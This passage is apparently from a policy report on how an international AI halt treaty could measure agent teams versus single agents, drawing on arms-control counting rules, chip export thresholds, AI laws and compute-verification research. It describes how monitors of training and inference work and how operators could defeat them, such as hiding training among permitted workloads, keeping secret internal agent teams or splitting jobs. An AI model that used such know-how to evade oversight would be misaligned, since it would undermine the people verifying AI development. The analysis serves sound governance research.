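There is strong evidence that agent teams work faster. Teams finished the same robot tasks in less than half the time, with similar success rates. Bun's agents did in 11 days what its creator thought would take a small human team a year, and they wrote 64 pieces at once, which one agent could not have done. Teams are faster only when parts of the work can be done at the same time, which is why the Minecraft teams gained nothing.

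Teams can also do more work in total. The DNA search is the clearest example, and fixing the separate test failures in the compiler project is another. Such work needs little coordination, and teams can do more of it by adding agents as long as there are separate places to search or faults to repair.

There is some evidence that teams can complete longer indivisible tasks, but it is incomplete. The best controlled example is the mathematical proof in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which compared teams with a hundred separate agents and found that the teams made more progress. But a higher score on one proof does not establish a task horizon, and no single agent had the team's whole budget. The compiler was a connected job far beyond its model's measured horizon, but its creator helped divide it, and nobody tested a single agent under the same conditions.

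Planning may limit how far such results extend. Cotra suspects that dividing a six-month project into pieces that agents could complete without understanding the wider project might itself be a two-month task. By that estimate, a team working unaided would first have to do about 334 hours' worth of planning, twice a 167-hour cutoff. A person did important parts of the planning for both the compiler and Bun.

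The missing experiment would give one model the same long tasks in three setups: a single agent, a group of separate agents whose best result counts, and a team that can communicate. Each setup would have the same total token budget and enough time to use it. The separate agents are needed because a team could otherwise win just by making more attempts. The single agent should be allowed to restart with its own notes, so that it doesn't lose only because its context window filled up.

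The tasks should be connected jobs that take a person about 50 to 400 hours. Evaluators would bar human help and score the results with tests the agents had never seen. They could then estimate a time horizon for each setup.

If each attempt cost $20,000, as the compiler did, the computing for one attempt at 30 tasks with each of three setups would cost about $1.8 million. Six attempts each, as in METR's standard procedure, would cost about $10.8 million. Timing one person on every task would add roughly $600,000 if the tasks averaged 200 hours and programmers earned $100 an hour. These sums are large for a research group but much less than states would spend to enforce a halt.

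## How arms control, export rules and AI law define what is counted

Negotiators may have to write a trigger before anyone runs that experiment. Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear missiles and computer chips, where a limit on each item did not cover what the items could do together. Some of the resulting rules count individual parts, some assign each part a fixed number, some add the parts up, and some regulate the owner.

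### Launchers and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a 1972 agreement that counted launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles. *1972 SALT I* (1972) barred both sides from starting to build fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July that year. It limited submarine launchers to the number in service or under construction, plus replacements for older launchers. Satellites could photograph silos, so each side could check the other's total.

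A missile can carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The American Minuteman III carried up to three. If a country replaces 100 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, it can go from 100 warheads to 300 without adding a launcher. The United States had tested such warheads by the time the SALT talks opened in late 1969, five years before the Soviet Union did, and the negotiators did not restrict them. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the growth in warheads seriously undercut both SALT I and its successor, SALT II.

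The launcher limit did not cause that growth. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple warheads, which threatened the Soviet Union's limited missile defences. But the official count stayed the same while the number of targets each side could hit rose. A treaty that tests one agent at a time could fail in the same way if teams improve faster than their members.

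Negotiators first responded by setting a separate limit on missiles with multiple warheads, the more dangerous type. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that in 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads. SALT II, which the United States signed but never ratified, counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as having them, but it did not limit the total number of warheads.

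The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, did. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* allows each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. Each type of missile had an agreed number. A Minuteman III counted as three warheads and a Soviet SS-18 as ten, so the total was

W = n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + n_k a_k

where n is how many missiles of a type a country had deployed and a is the number attributed to that type. Inspectors did not need an exact count of the warheads on every missile. They only had to confirm that a missile carried no more than its number. START I also banned flight tests with more warheads than the agreed number, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, which made it hard for either side to exceed that number in secret.

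New START, signed in 2010, replaced attributed warhead numbers with an actual count for missiles. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives the limits as 1,550 deployed warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Article III of the *New START Treaty* counts the re-entry vehicles on each missile, which are protective shells that each hold one warhead. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that START I had not counted these directly. A hundred Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each would normally have counted as 300 warheads under START I, but counted as 100 under New START. The parties could accept this because inspectors could visit bases and check how many warheads were on a missile they chose.

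Bombers usually carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so an actual count would have been close to zero. New START instead kept an attributed number for them, counting each bomber as one warhead. A B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 60 B-52s able to carry 1,200 warheads would have counted as 60. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that, partly because of this rule, the treaty might not require any cut in operational warheads. New START expired in February 2026.

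Testing a team of agents directly would resemble New START's count of warheads on missiles. Attribution would suit a treaty whose inspectors could test single agents but not every team someone might build from them. The parties could assume, for example, that any agent with a given horizon can work in a team with several times that horizon. If the assumed number is far too low, as in the bomber rule, most of what the treaty is supposed to limit goes uncounted.

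### Chips that buyers could combine

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, first set its limits for individual chips. Its October 2022 rule restricted exports to China of chips with high processing performance and a fast connection to other chips. The connection speed was a rough measure of how well the chips would work as a group. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions for China with slower connections. BIS dropped the connection speed criterion in October 2023, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

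BIS replaced it with a test of performance density. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the stated purpose is to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that would be as powerful in combination as a restricted one. BIS had also learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI as the controlled ones. The rule uses two quantities:

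total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimetres

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most restricted | 4,800 or more | any |
| Most restricted | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less restricted | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less restricted | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

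Exporters of the most restricted data-centre chips needed a licence, and BIS would normally refuse one for China. Exporters could send less restricted chips to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt if they were neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

The density test works because dividing a chip does not change its density. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6, and a manufacturer divides the design into three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each. Each is well below 4,800 but still has a density of 6, so it is in the most restricted category. A buyer could instead use three older chips with the same TPP and an area of 600 square millimetres each, which fall outside both categories. They would take 1,800 square millimetres of silicon instead of 800, so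 they would cost more to make and run. The test does not cover the smallest chips. Four chips with a TPP of 1,200 each also add up to 4,800, but they are not controlled at any density.

For agents, the equivalent would be a property of a single agent that predicts how well a group of them would do. A long horizon is part of it, but the earlier calculations suggest that a team's performance also depends on how often its agents accept bad work when checking each other, how well they plan, and how many pieces of a job none of them can do. Inspectors could measure all of these on single agents. Engineers can calculate a chip's density from its specifications, but nobody has yet shown that these measurements predict a team's horizon.

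BIS has since relaxed its treatment of individual chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. Exporters still need a licence to send them to China, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 in the 2023 rule. One condition caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

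Two other rules added up computing power across many chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in a guide that a company with its own authorisation would have a separate allocation, so its chips would not count against the host country's quota. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

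That November rule closes a different route to combined computing power. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, since a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), renting out computing over a network had not counted as an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to prevent this kind of circumvention. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. At Perkins Coie's conversion rate, that is about 760 high-end chips.

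Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that the total includes "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share work as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't get under the limit by dividing the chips between two connected buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. A customer could apparently still rent 11 million TPP from each of three unconnected operators, because the total covers a data centre or a linked group, not everything one customer rents.

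A trigger for agent teams would need a similar definition of a link. Two groups of agents that exchange unfinished work are in practice one team, even if they run in different buildings under different companies' accounts, but just using the same public website doesn't make agents a team. Cases in between are harder, such as agents that post notes on a forum that other developers' agents can read.

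### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes AI models from the AI systems that contain them. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many applications. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce content, decisions or other outputs that can affect its surroundings. Under the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A scaffold would be such a component. The definition of a system does not limit how many models it can contain, so a planner and the forty agents it directs would probably count as one system.

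The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Duties for systems mostly depend on their use. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit. A team of agents that writes software or does AI research would not usually be in those fields, so the duties most relevant to a halt are those for models.

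The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, brings tools and scaffolds into model testing. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show they are meeting their duties. Signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, including fine-tuning and adjusting the scaffold, tools and computing available during the test. Their elicitation must at least match what malicious users could realistically achieve and the conditions in which people are expected to use the model. This is close to the broad version of measuring a model, in which evaluators look for the best result under any reasonable elicitation. The code also lists access to other AI models and the ability to run many copies in parallel as possible sources of risk. An evaluator could use the code to justify testing a team, but it does not set a team size, a budget or a horizon.

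The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out when a changed model counts as a new one, which a treaty would also have to decide. If the original developer trains a model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. If another company modifies it, that company becomes the provider of a new model when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A treaty that identified models by their hashes could borrow this approach to avoid treating every minute of further training as a new model. But the compute that customers use to run a finished model does not count towards the thresholds, so a developer could go from one copy to ten thousand without changing its legal position.

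The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that kept its most capable agents in its own laboratory could argue that the duties did not yet apply, which would be a serious gap in a treaty about runaway AI research.

### Developers in California and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its duties on developers. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally. The EU's definition may miss this internal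 use.

SB 53 still depends on a definition of a model. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that varies in autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU defines an AI *system* in almost the same way. A treaty that used "model" or "system" without defining it could therefore mean different things to negotiators from Brussels and Sacramento.

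The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would regulate AI systems. Developers would have to submit any "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing it. The bill's definition of artificial superintelligence includes the ability to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, but it does not specify a number of hours. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

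| Law or bill | Main subject | Training compute threshold | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | models and systems, separately | 10²⁵, for systemic risk | providers of models; providers and users of systems |
| California's SB 53 | developers | 10²⁶ | developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | systems | 10²⁶ | developers, including those who substantially modify a system |

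Regulating the developer avoids some disputes about units, because a company has to consider the risks of its models however it uses them. SB 53 lets large developers define their own thresholds for dangerous ability, which works for a transparency law but would not give a treaty a common cutoff. SB 53 also leaves out a company that builds a powerful agent team entirely from other companies' models, because that company has not trained a frontier model. The federal bill might cover the company for substantially modifying a system, but it is unclear whether a team of two models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each would count as one system above the threshold or two below it.

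### Where agents differ from missiles and chips

A missile takes months to build, but a developer can start ten thousand copies of an agent in minutes and delete them before an inspector arrives, so a limit on the number of agents would be nearly impossible to enforce. The chips that run the agents are physical and can handle only so many copies at once, which is one reason proposals for a halt include chip monitoring. Chip thresholds vary widely. The MIRI draft would cover clusters equivalent to 16 H100s, while the American threshold for remote access is nearly 50 times higher.

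Horizons also can't be added together the way warhead counts can. The computing power of two chips is roughly the sum of their separate performance, less some loss in moving data between them. But if forty agents each have a 27-hour horizon, the total of 1,080 hours does not describe what they can do together.

An attributed number would be much less stable for agents than it was for missiles. A missile's design limited how many warheads it could carry, and a country that wanted to add more generally had to run flight tests that the other side could observe. A team's advantage depends partly on software that a developer can rewrite and test in private. A better checker alone can make the team's horizon several times longer. START I could attribute three warheads to each Minuteman III for years, but the number in a treaty on agents would need to be revised as checkers and planners improved.

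Rules based on ownership are easier to apply to AI, because a company cannot copy itself to avoid a duty and its legal identity does not change when it rewrites its software. These rules fail when the weights leave the owner's control. If a thief copies a model, or a developer publishes it, people with no reporting duties can build agent teams from it, and the original developer may never learn what those teams can do.

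## What inspectors could check and what a halt could stop

Negotiators can write a treaty that measures one thing and restricts another. For example, the treaty could require tests of agent teams and, when a team crosses the cutoff, halt only the training of new models.

Suppose a developer builds the forty-agent team in the earlier example from models it already has, and the team reaches 400 hours, well above the 167-hour cutoff. The halt begins and the developer stops training, but the team can go on finishing 400-hour jobs because the weights and the planner are still on the developer's computers. If horizons would otherwise have kept doubling every 3.6 months, the halt still prevents roughly a tenfold rise over the next year. But if the parties chose 167 hours because they thought that ability was dangerous, a ban on training doesn't remove the danger already present.

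Scher and colleagues give a similar reason for halting early. They argue that once a trained AI could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference (the running of finished models) as well as training. Their draft agreement concentrates on training, partly because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem capable enough to need the more invasive controls. The proposal in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* would also pause all new training while existing models kept running.

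### Halting earlier or limiting use

Programmers can still improve planners and checkers during a halt on training, so a team's horizon may keep growing. The parties could allow for this by setting the cutoff well below the level they fear. If better software might double that horizon twice, parties that feared a 167-hour team would have to stop training when a team reached about 42 hours. The best public models already reach 27 hours as single agents, and some teams may have passed 42 hours on work that divides easily.

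Alternatively, the parties could restrict what people do with existing models.

| Restriction | What it would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new frontier training | more capable models | teams of existing models, and better software for them |
| Limit on computing per job | the largest teams in monitored data centres | small teams, and large jobs disguised as several small ones |
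| Approved models, scaffolds and uses | known dangerous combinations | approved models secretly put to banned uses |
| Deletion of a model's weights | all use of the model, if no copy survives | stolen or published copies |
| Switching off chips | everything on those chips, including harmless work | chips that inspectors don't know about |

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, gives sample rules for an agreement that include an approval requirement and a list of banned uses. Developers would have to register scaffolds as well as models, and get approval even for systems they used only internally. Cankaya expects the use of an approved model for banned work to be the hardest violation to catch.

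The MIRI agreement doesn't make clear whether it would restrict improvements to the software that coordinates agent teams. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change a model's weights, such as prompting. Yet its commentary says a research ban would need to cover advances in inference. Drafters who wanted to stop people from improving planners would have to state that in the treaty text.

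### Telling training from inference

Under the MIRI agreement, every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalent chips would be in a declared facility open to inspection. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check. If the agreement's technical body still couldn't rule out prohibited activity, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

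Recent experiments suggest that some of these measurements can work. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging corrections to the weights, in a regular cycle of about a second. Inference is less regular. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training from inference and non-AI work by the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip.

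A stricter check learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one on an H200 running a small model. The check caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An operator could also defeat the check by training while inspectors recorded the permitted work. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the check missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

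A power meter on a whole data centre would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this approach and detected at least 96% of training that the operator did not try to hide. They still caught 87% of training runs within a day when the operator used the best disguise they found, which almost doubled the computing needed to train a small model to the same standard. However, they had no measurements from a real facility, and a battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the signal.

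Training and inference differ even more in network traffic. On a four-chip test cluster, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured about 100,000 times as much traffic between machines during training as during inference. They suggest capping the connection between machines at about one megabyte per second, which would make large-scale training impractically slow. As built, their monitor runs on the operator's own machines and is easy to fool. They also leave open whether a cap would stop reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference with a little training. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent growth in AI ability.

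None of these methods would reveal a team, because a working team only runs inference. A cap wouldn't slow it much either. The forty agents' total budget of 320 million tokens is about 640 megabytes at two bytes a token. Even if every token had to cross the capped connection, the transfer would take only 11 minutes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, chosen because today's agents only need to output text. At that rate, the same traffic would take less than two hours, spread over a job that might last days.

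### Evidence for a model, a scaffold and a team

To test a model, inspectors need its weights or a secure way to run it. They also need to know that the developer is still using the model they tested. Comparing hashes shows that two files match, but not which file is answering requests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that lets outsiders confirm what is running inside. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state, and that most of the methods they review need years of research.

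Inspectors could also check the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a system, designed to catch theft of weights, that logs every request and answer along with the model release, the code version and the random seed. A separate server then reruns a random sample on a trusted copy of the model. If a developer substitutes another model in a share x of logged requests, and a rerun always exposes the switch, the chance of catching at least one in n reruns is

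1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

If one in every thousand requests involved a substitution, rerunning a random sample of 3,000 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. But inspectors can only sample requests that were logged. Cankaya would therefore put taps on the network cables to record hashes of all the traffic, so that an operator could not leave out or rewrite entries later. Nobody has yet shown that the whole system can withstand a hostile state.

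For a scaffold, the developer could give inspectors the code and a hash of each version, and *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that an enclave can also confirm which code is running. That works if the scaffold runs in the data centre, but many scaffolds run on a customer's computer and send requests to the model over the internet. In that case, inspectors at the data centre could see the scaffold's prompts in the log, but not the program that generated them.

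To test an agent team, inspectors would need the planner and checker, every model and scaffold, the number of copies, the total computing used and a record of any human help. They could get all this in an arranged test by running the team on computers they control. Recognising a team in ordinary use is much harder, because forty agents sharing one job may draw the same power and use the same number of tokens as forty agents serving separate customers. The logs could show the difference if they recorded which requests belonged to one job, or if someone read enough of them to notice agents passing work to each other.

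Reading customers' logs could expose private information and trade secrets. In Cankaya's design, the logs stay in the operator's building, and an isolated computer there gives inspectors only answers in an agreed format. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world. This would cover requests from outside, but agents in the same building can exchange messages without using that connection. If an agent team used models from three companies, each company's logs would contain only part of the job.

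Inspectors can therefore test a team much more reliably than they can detect one. A treaty could use team tests to decide when a halt begins even if nobody could watch every team afterwards, but a limit on running teams would depend on detecting them.

### A scaffold published after the test

In the earlier example, the student's scaffold raised a tested model's task horizon from 120 hours to 170. The developer had done nothing wrong and should not face a penalty, and the student might not have known that the treaty existed. The treaty body should be responsible for retesting, and the developer would have to provide the model.

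Detection is fairly easy here because the scaffold is public. Inspectors could try each promising new scaffold on a small set of practice tasks and order a full test if the result suggested that a model might cross the cutoff. The MIRI agreement is a partial precedent because its technical body could test models trained under it, and its commentary mentions that new prompting methods might make an old AI much better at an important task.

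Models close to the cutoff need regular tests more often. If better scaffolds double a model's horizon every D months, a model measured at h hours would reach a cutoff of C hours after

D × log₂(C/h)

months. Suppose D is 12, which is only an assumption. A model at 120 hours would need a new test within about six months, while one at 42 hours could wait two years unless an unusually good scaffold appeared. If the retest put the model above the cutoff, the halt would begin, but the scaffold would stay public. The developer could limit how much computing each customer used, provided it had not published the weights.

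### An open model in an outsider's team

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights after a single-agent test measures a task horizon of 60 hours, and an outsider then combines forty copies into a team with a horizon of 200 hours. The outsider should be responsible for reporting the team, but may be a hobbyist or live in a country outside the treaty. The developer can't take the weights back. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public, though they think governments could prevent large modifications.

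The outsider might not need many chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite measurements of up to roughly 10,000 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1. At a hundredth of that speed, 16 chips could process the team's 320 million tokens in about 56 hours. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and the MIRI agreement would allow a cluster that size to run unmonitored. If the outsider rented chips from a cloud company that kept suitable logs, the company might notice the team. Otherwise, inspectors might learn of the team only when the outsider published the result or the work caused harm.

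The important test therefore comes before publication, when inspectors should test an open model in the best teams they can build and add an allowance for better ones. This would be stricter than the rule for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but the difference is reasonable because the developer can still restrict that model later. After publication, the treaty body should retest the strongest open models whenever a new scaffold passes the screening test, without waiting for the developer to ask.

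### A secret team inside a developer

If a developer submits an ordinary agent for testing and keeps a better agent team for its own researchers, the developer is clearly responsible, and its government has a duty to investigate. But the secret team may use approved models on declared chips, so the hashes would match and the power meters would show permitted inference. The compiler project described earlier cost just under $20,000, which would be easy to overlook in a large laboratory's computing bill.

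Inspectors are more likely to learn of such a team from people than from meters. The MIRI agreement provides for interviews with researchers, for auditors from the United States and China inside selected high-risk organisations, and for asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The auditors would enforce limits on research, so a treaty with a team trigger would also have to require them to look for undeclared scaffolds. METR's access to Anthropic suggests that a company may let outsiders in, though a rival state's auditors would be much less welcome. Auditors could also compare a developer's total computing use with the amount that customer requests and declared projects account for, and ask about any large remainder.

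Developers should have to report a new internal scaffold before relying on it for important research. If auditors find an unreported scaffold, a retest is due immediately, using that exact version and the developer's real budget.

Most of these checks would fail if the data centre were hidden too. Cankaya's system covers only facilities that inspectors know about, as the forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, acknowledges. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI chips. Six would use satellites to look for hidden facilities, and five would monitor power use. Scher and colleagues think a site with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research,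 including methods for finding covert projects, but ranks them by informal judgment.

The MIRI agreement would also allow challenge inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country. The governing council would have to approve each one unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, so these inspections would be weakest against the two countries most able to build a secret team of AI agents.

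### Whether retesting makes the trigger unstable

Every retest gives a model another chance to cross the cutoff by luck. If a model that is really below the cutoff has a 5% chance of measuring above it on each test, a false halt is unlikely with one test a year, but twelve independent tests bring the chance of at least one false crossing to 46%. Companies could not plan around a rule like that, and governments might abandon it after the first expensive mistake. Cankaya similarly argues that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault in monitoring equipment as deliberate cheating.

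The parties could require a second test, with new tasks, before a full halt. If the errors in the two tests were independent, the chance of a false crossing would be 0.25% in each round and about 3% over twelve rounds. The errors would not be fully independent, because the same people might time both sets of tasks or make the same scoring mistake in both. Different teams of inspectors should therefore prepare the two sets.

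Requiring confirmation also makes a real crossing easier to miss. A model exactly at the cutoff would measure above it about half the time, so it would do so on both tests only a quarter of the time. To reduce the risk of waiting, the parties could freeze frontier training for 30 days after the first crossing while inspectors ran the second test. The MIRI agreement gives its director-general a similar emergency power to change the compute thresholds for 30 days before the governing council has to approve the change. METR needs at least a week or two for a single-agent evaluation, so 30 days might be enough if inspectors had prepared the second set of tasks and timed humans on them in advance. Testing a large team of agents could take longer.

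Some changes in the result would reflect real changes in capability. If a new scaffold turns a 120-hour model into a 170-hour one, a rule against retesting would keep the official figure at 120 even though people could do more with the model. The parties can make the rule more predictable by publishing the test schedule and the conditions for extra tests. They should also require more than one lower result to end a halt, or training could stop and start with small changes in the measurements.

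## One developer under four treaty wordings

Suppose a treaty halts frontier training at a time horizon of 160 hours (four 40-hour weeks), and inspectors visit a developer with one strong model. The model's horizon is 27 hours in a reference scaffold and 35 hours in the developer's own. The developer also runs the model in teams with a planner and a checker, and these teams have a horizon of about 230 hours on work that is easy to divide.

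This developer is fictional, and the example is not a forecast. The first figure is the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models. The second assumes a modest gain from a better scaffold. The third comes from the earlier calculation for 27-hour agents whose checker accepts a tenth of bad work.

| Rule | What inspectors test | Result | Cutoff | When the halt begins |
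|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one agent in a reference scaffold | 27 hours | 160 hours | in about 9 months |
| 2 | the best single agent from several scaffolds | 35 hours | 160 hours | in about 8 months |
| 3 | a team with a fixed token budget | 230 hours | 160 hours | now |
| 4 | one agent, with a lower cutoff to allow for teams | 27 hours | 19 hours | now |

The dates assume that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

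### Rule 1: one agent in a reference scaffold

> The parties shall halt frontier training when any model, running as one agent in the scaffold described in Annex A and using at most 16 million tokens per task, has a 50% time horizon of 160 hours or more.

The developer is allowed to keep training, because 27 hours is about a sixth of the 160-hour cutoff. The rule doesn't cover the developer's agent teams, which already finish jobs longer than 160 hours. The easiest way to avoid the rule is to move engineers from work on the agent to work on the planner and checker, which requires no deception.

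A halt under this rule could still come too early if the test tasks are easier than real work. Naam (2026) calculated 33- and 41-fold gaps for OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If those gaps also held at a 50% success rate, an agent with a measured horizon of 160 hours would manage only four- or five-hour jobs inside a laboratory. The other three rules have the same weakness if they use the same kind of task.

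The token limit is the larger of the two standard budgets in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR chose those budgets for a task set with few tasks longer than 30 hours. A 160-hour task may need far more tokens, and the limit alone could then keep every model below the cutoff.

Running the agents is fairly cheap and takes about 1,000 runs over a week or two. Timing people costs more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. With 160-hour tasks, the same plan would take 16,000 hours and cost about $5 million. The treaty body could reuse the tasks for many models, but only while the tasks stayed secret.

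### Rule 2: the best single agent

> The parties shall halt frontier training when any model has a 50% time horizon of 160 hours or more while running as one agent, using at most 16 million tokens per task, in any scaffold that Annex B lists or that the model's developer uses.

The official result rises to 35 hours, which brings the halt forward by about six weeks. Training continues for now, and the rule still does not cover agent teams, which reach 230 hours.

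The clause does not limit how many copies of the model one agent may start, and such a limit would not separate agents from teams well. The developer's planner could work through a job one piece at a time, with a second copy checking each piece, and reach the same horizon as if many copies worked at once. The token limit separates them better. A 230-hour job has about 17 pieces of 13.5 hours, and each needs 1.36 attempts on average. At 8 million tokens an attempt, the job would take about 186 million tokens, nearly 12 times the limit. Without the token limit, the planner would count as a scaffold, the result would be 230 hours, and the halt would begin at once.

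False alarms are slightly more likely than under rule 1. If the test overstates the horizon by 24%, as in the earlier example of five equally good scaffolds, the halt would typically begin at a true horizon of about 129 hours, about a month early.

Full tests in five scaffolds would take about 5,000 runs, though inspectors could avoid most of these by trying the scaffolds on practice tasks first. The easiest way for a developer to get around the rule is to keep its best scaffold secret, but it gains little if that scaffold is only 30% better than the public ones, as in this example.

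### Rule 3: a team with a fixed budget

> The parties shall halt frontier training when any team of agents, working without human help and using at most 320 million tokens per task, has a 50% time horizon of 160 hours or more on the tasks in Annex C. The result shall count as the result of every model in the team.

The developer's agent team needs about 186 million tokens for a 230-hour job, which leaves 134 million in the budget for planning and checks. If the tasks in Annex C split well among the agents, the team stays within the budget and crosses the cutoff, so the halt begins now.

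If the tasks don't split well, the same team may fall far short. The earlier calculation gave a team horizon of about 43 hours when one piece in five was impossible for an agent. Suppose half the tasks are like that and the other half split well. The team would then finish about 35% of 160-hour tasks, and its horizon on the whole set would be about 90 hours. For the team to reach 160 hours, about 78% of the tasks would have to split well. The experts who choose the tasks would therefore influence the halt as much as the people who negotiated the cutoff.

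If inspectors choose too many tasks with ready-made tests, the halt may begin before agent teams can do what the parties fear. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Inspectors would also have trouble scoring such work, so they might leave it out.

Counting the team's result for every model in it avoids an argument over which one was responsible, but it can mislabel a weak model. If the team used a small open model with a one-hour horizon to check formatting, that model would officially have a horizon of 230 hours. A developer could add a rival's model to its team so that the rival's model counted as having crossed the cutoff. The drafters could limit this by exempting any model that the team can replace with a much weaker one without falling below the cutoff.

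The rule still misses teams that need a larger budget and teams built after the test. It is also the most expensive of the four. Six attempts at each of 30 tasks would cost $3.6 million if each attempt cost as much as the compiler project, not including the cost of timing humans.

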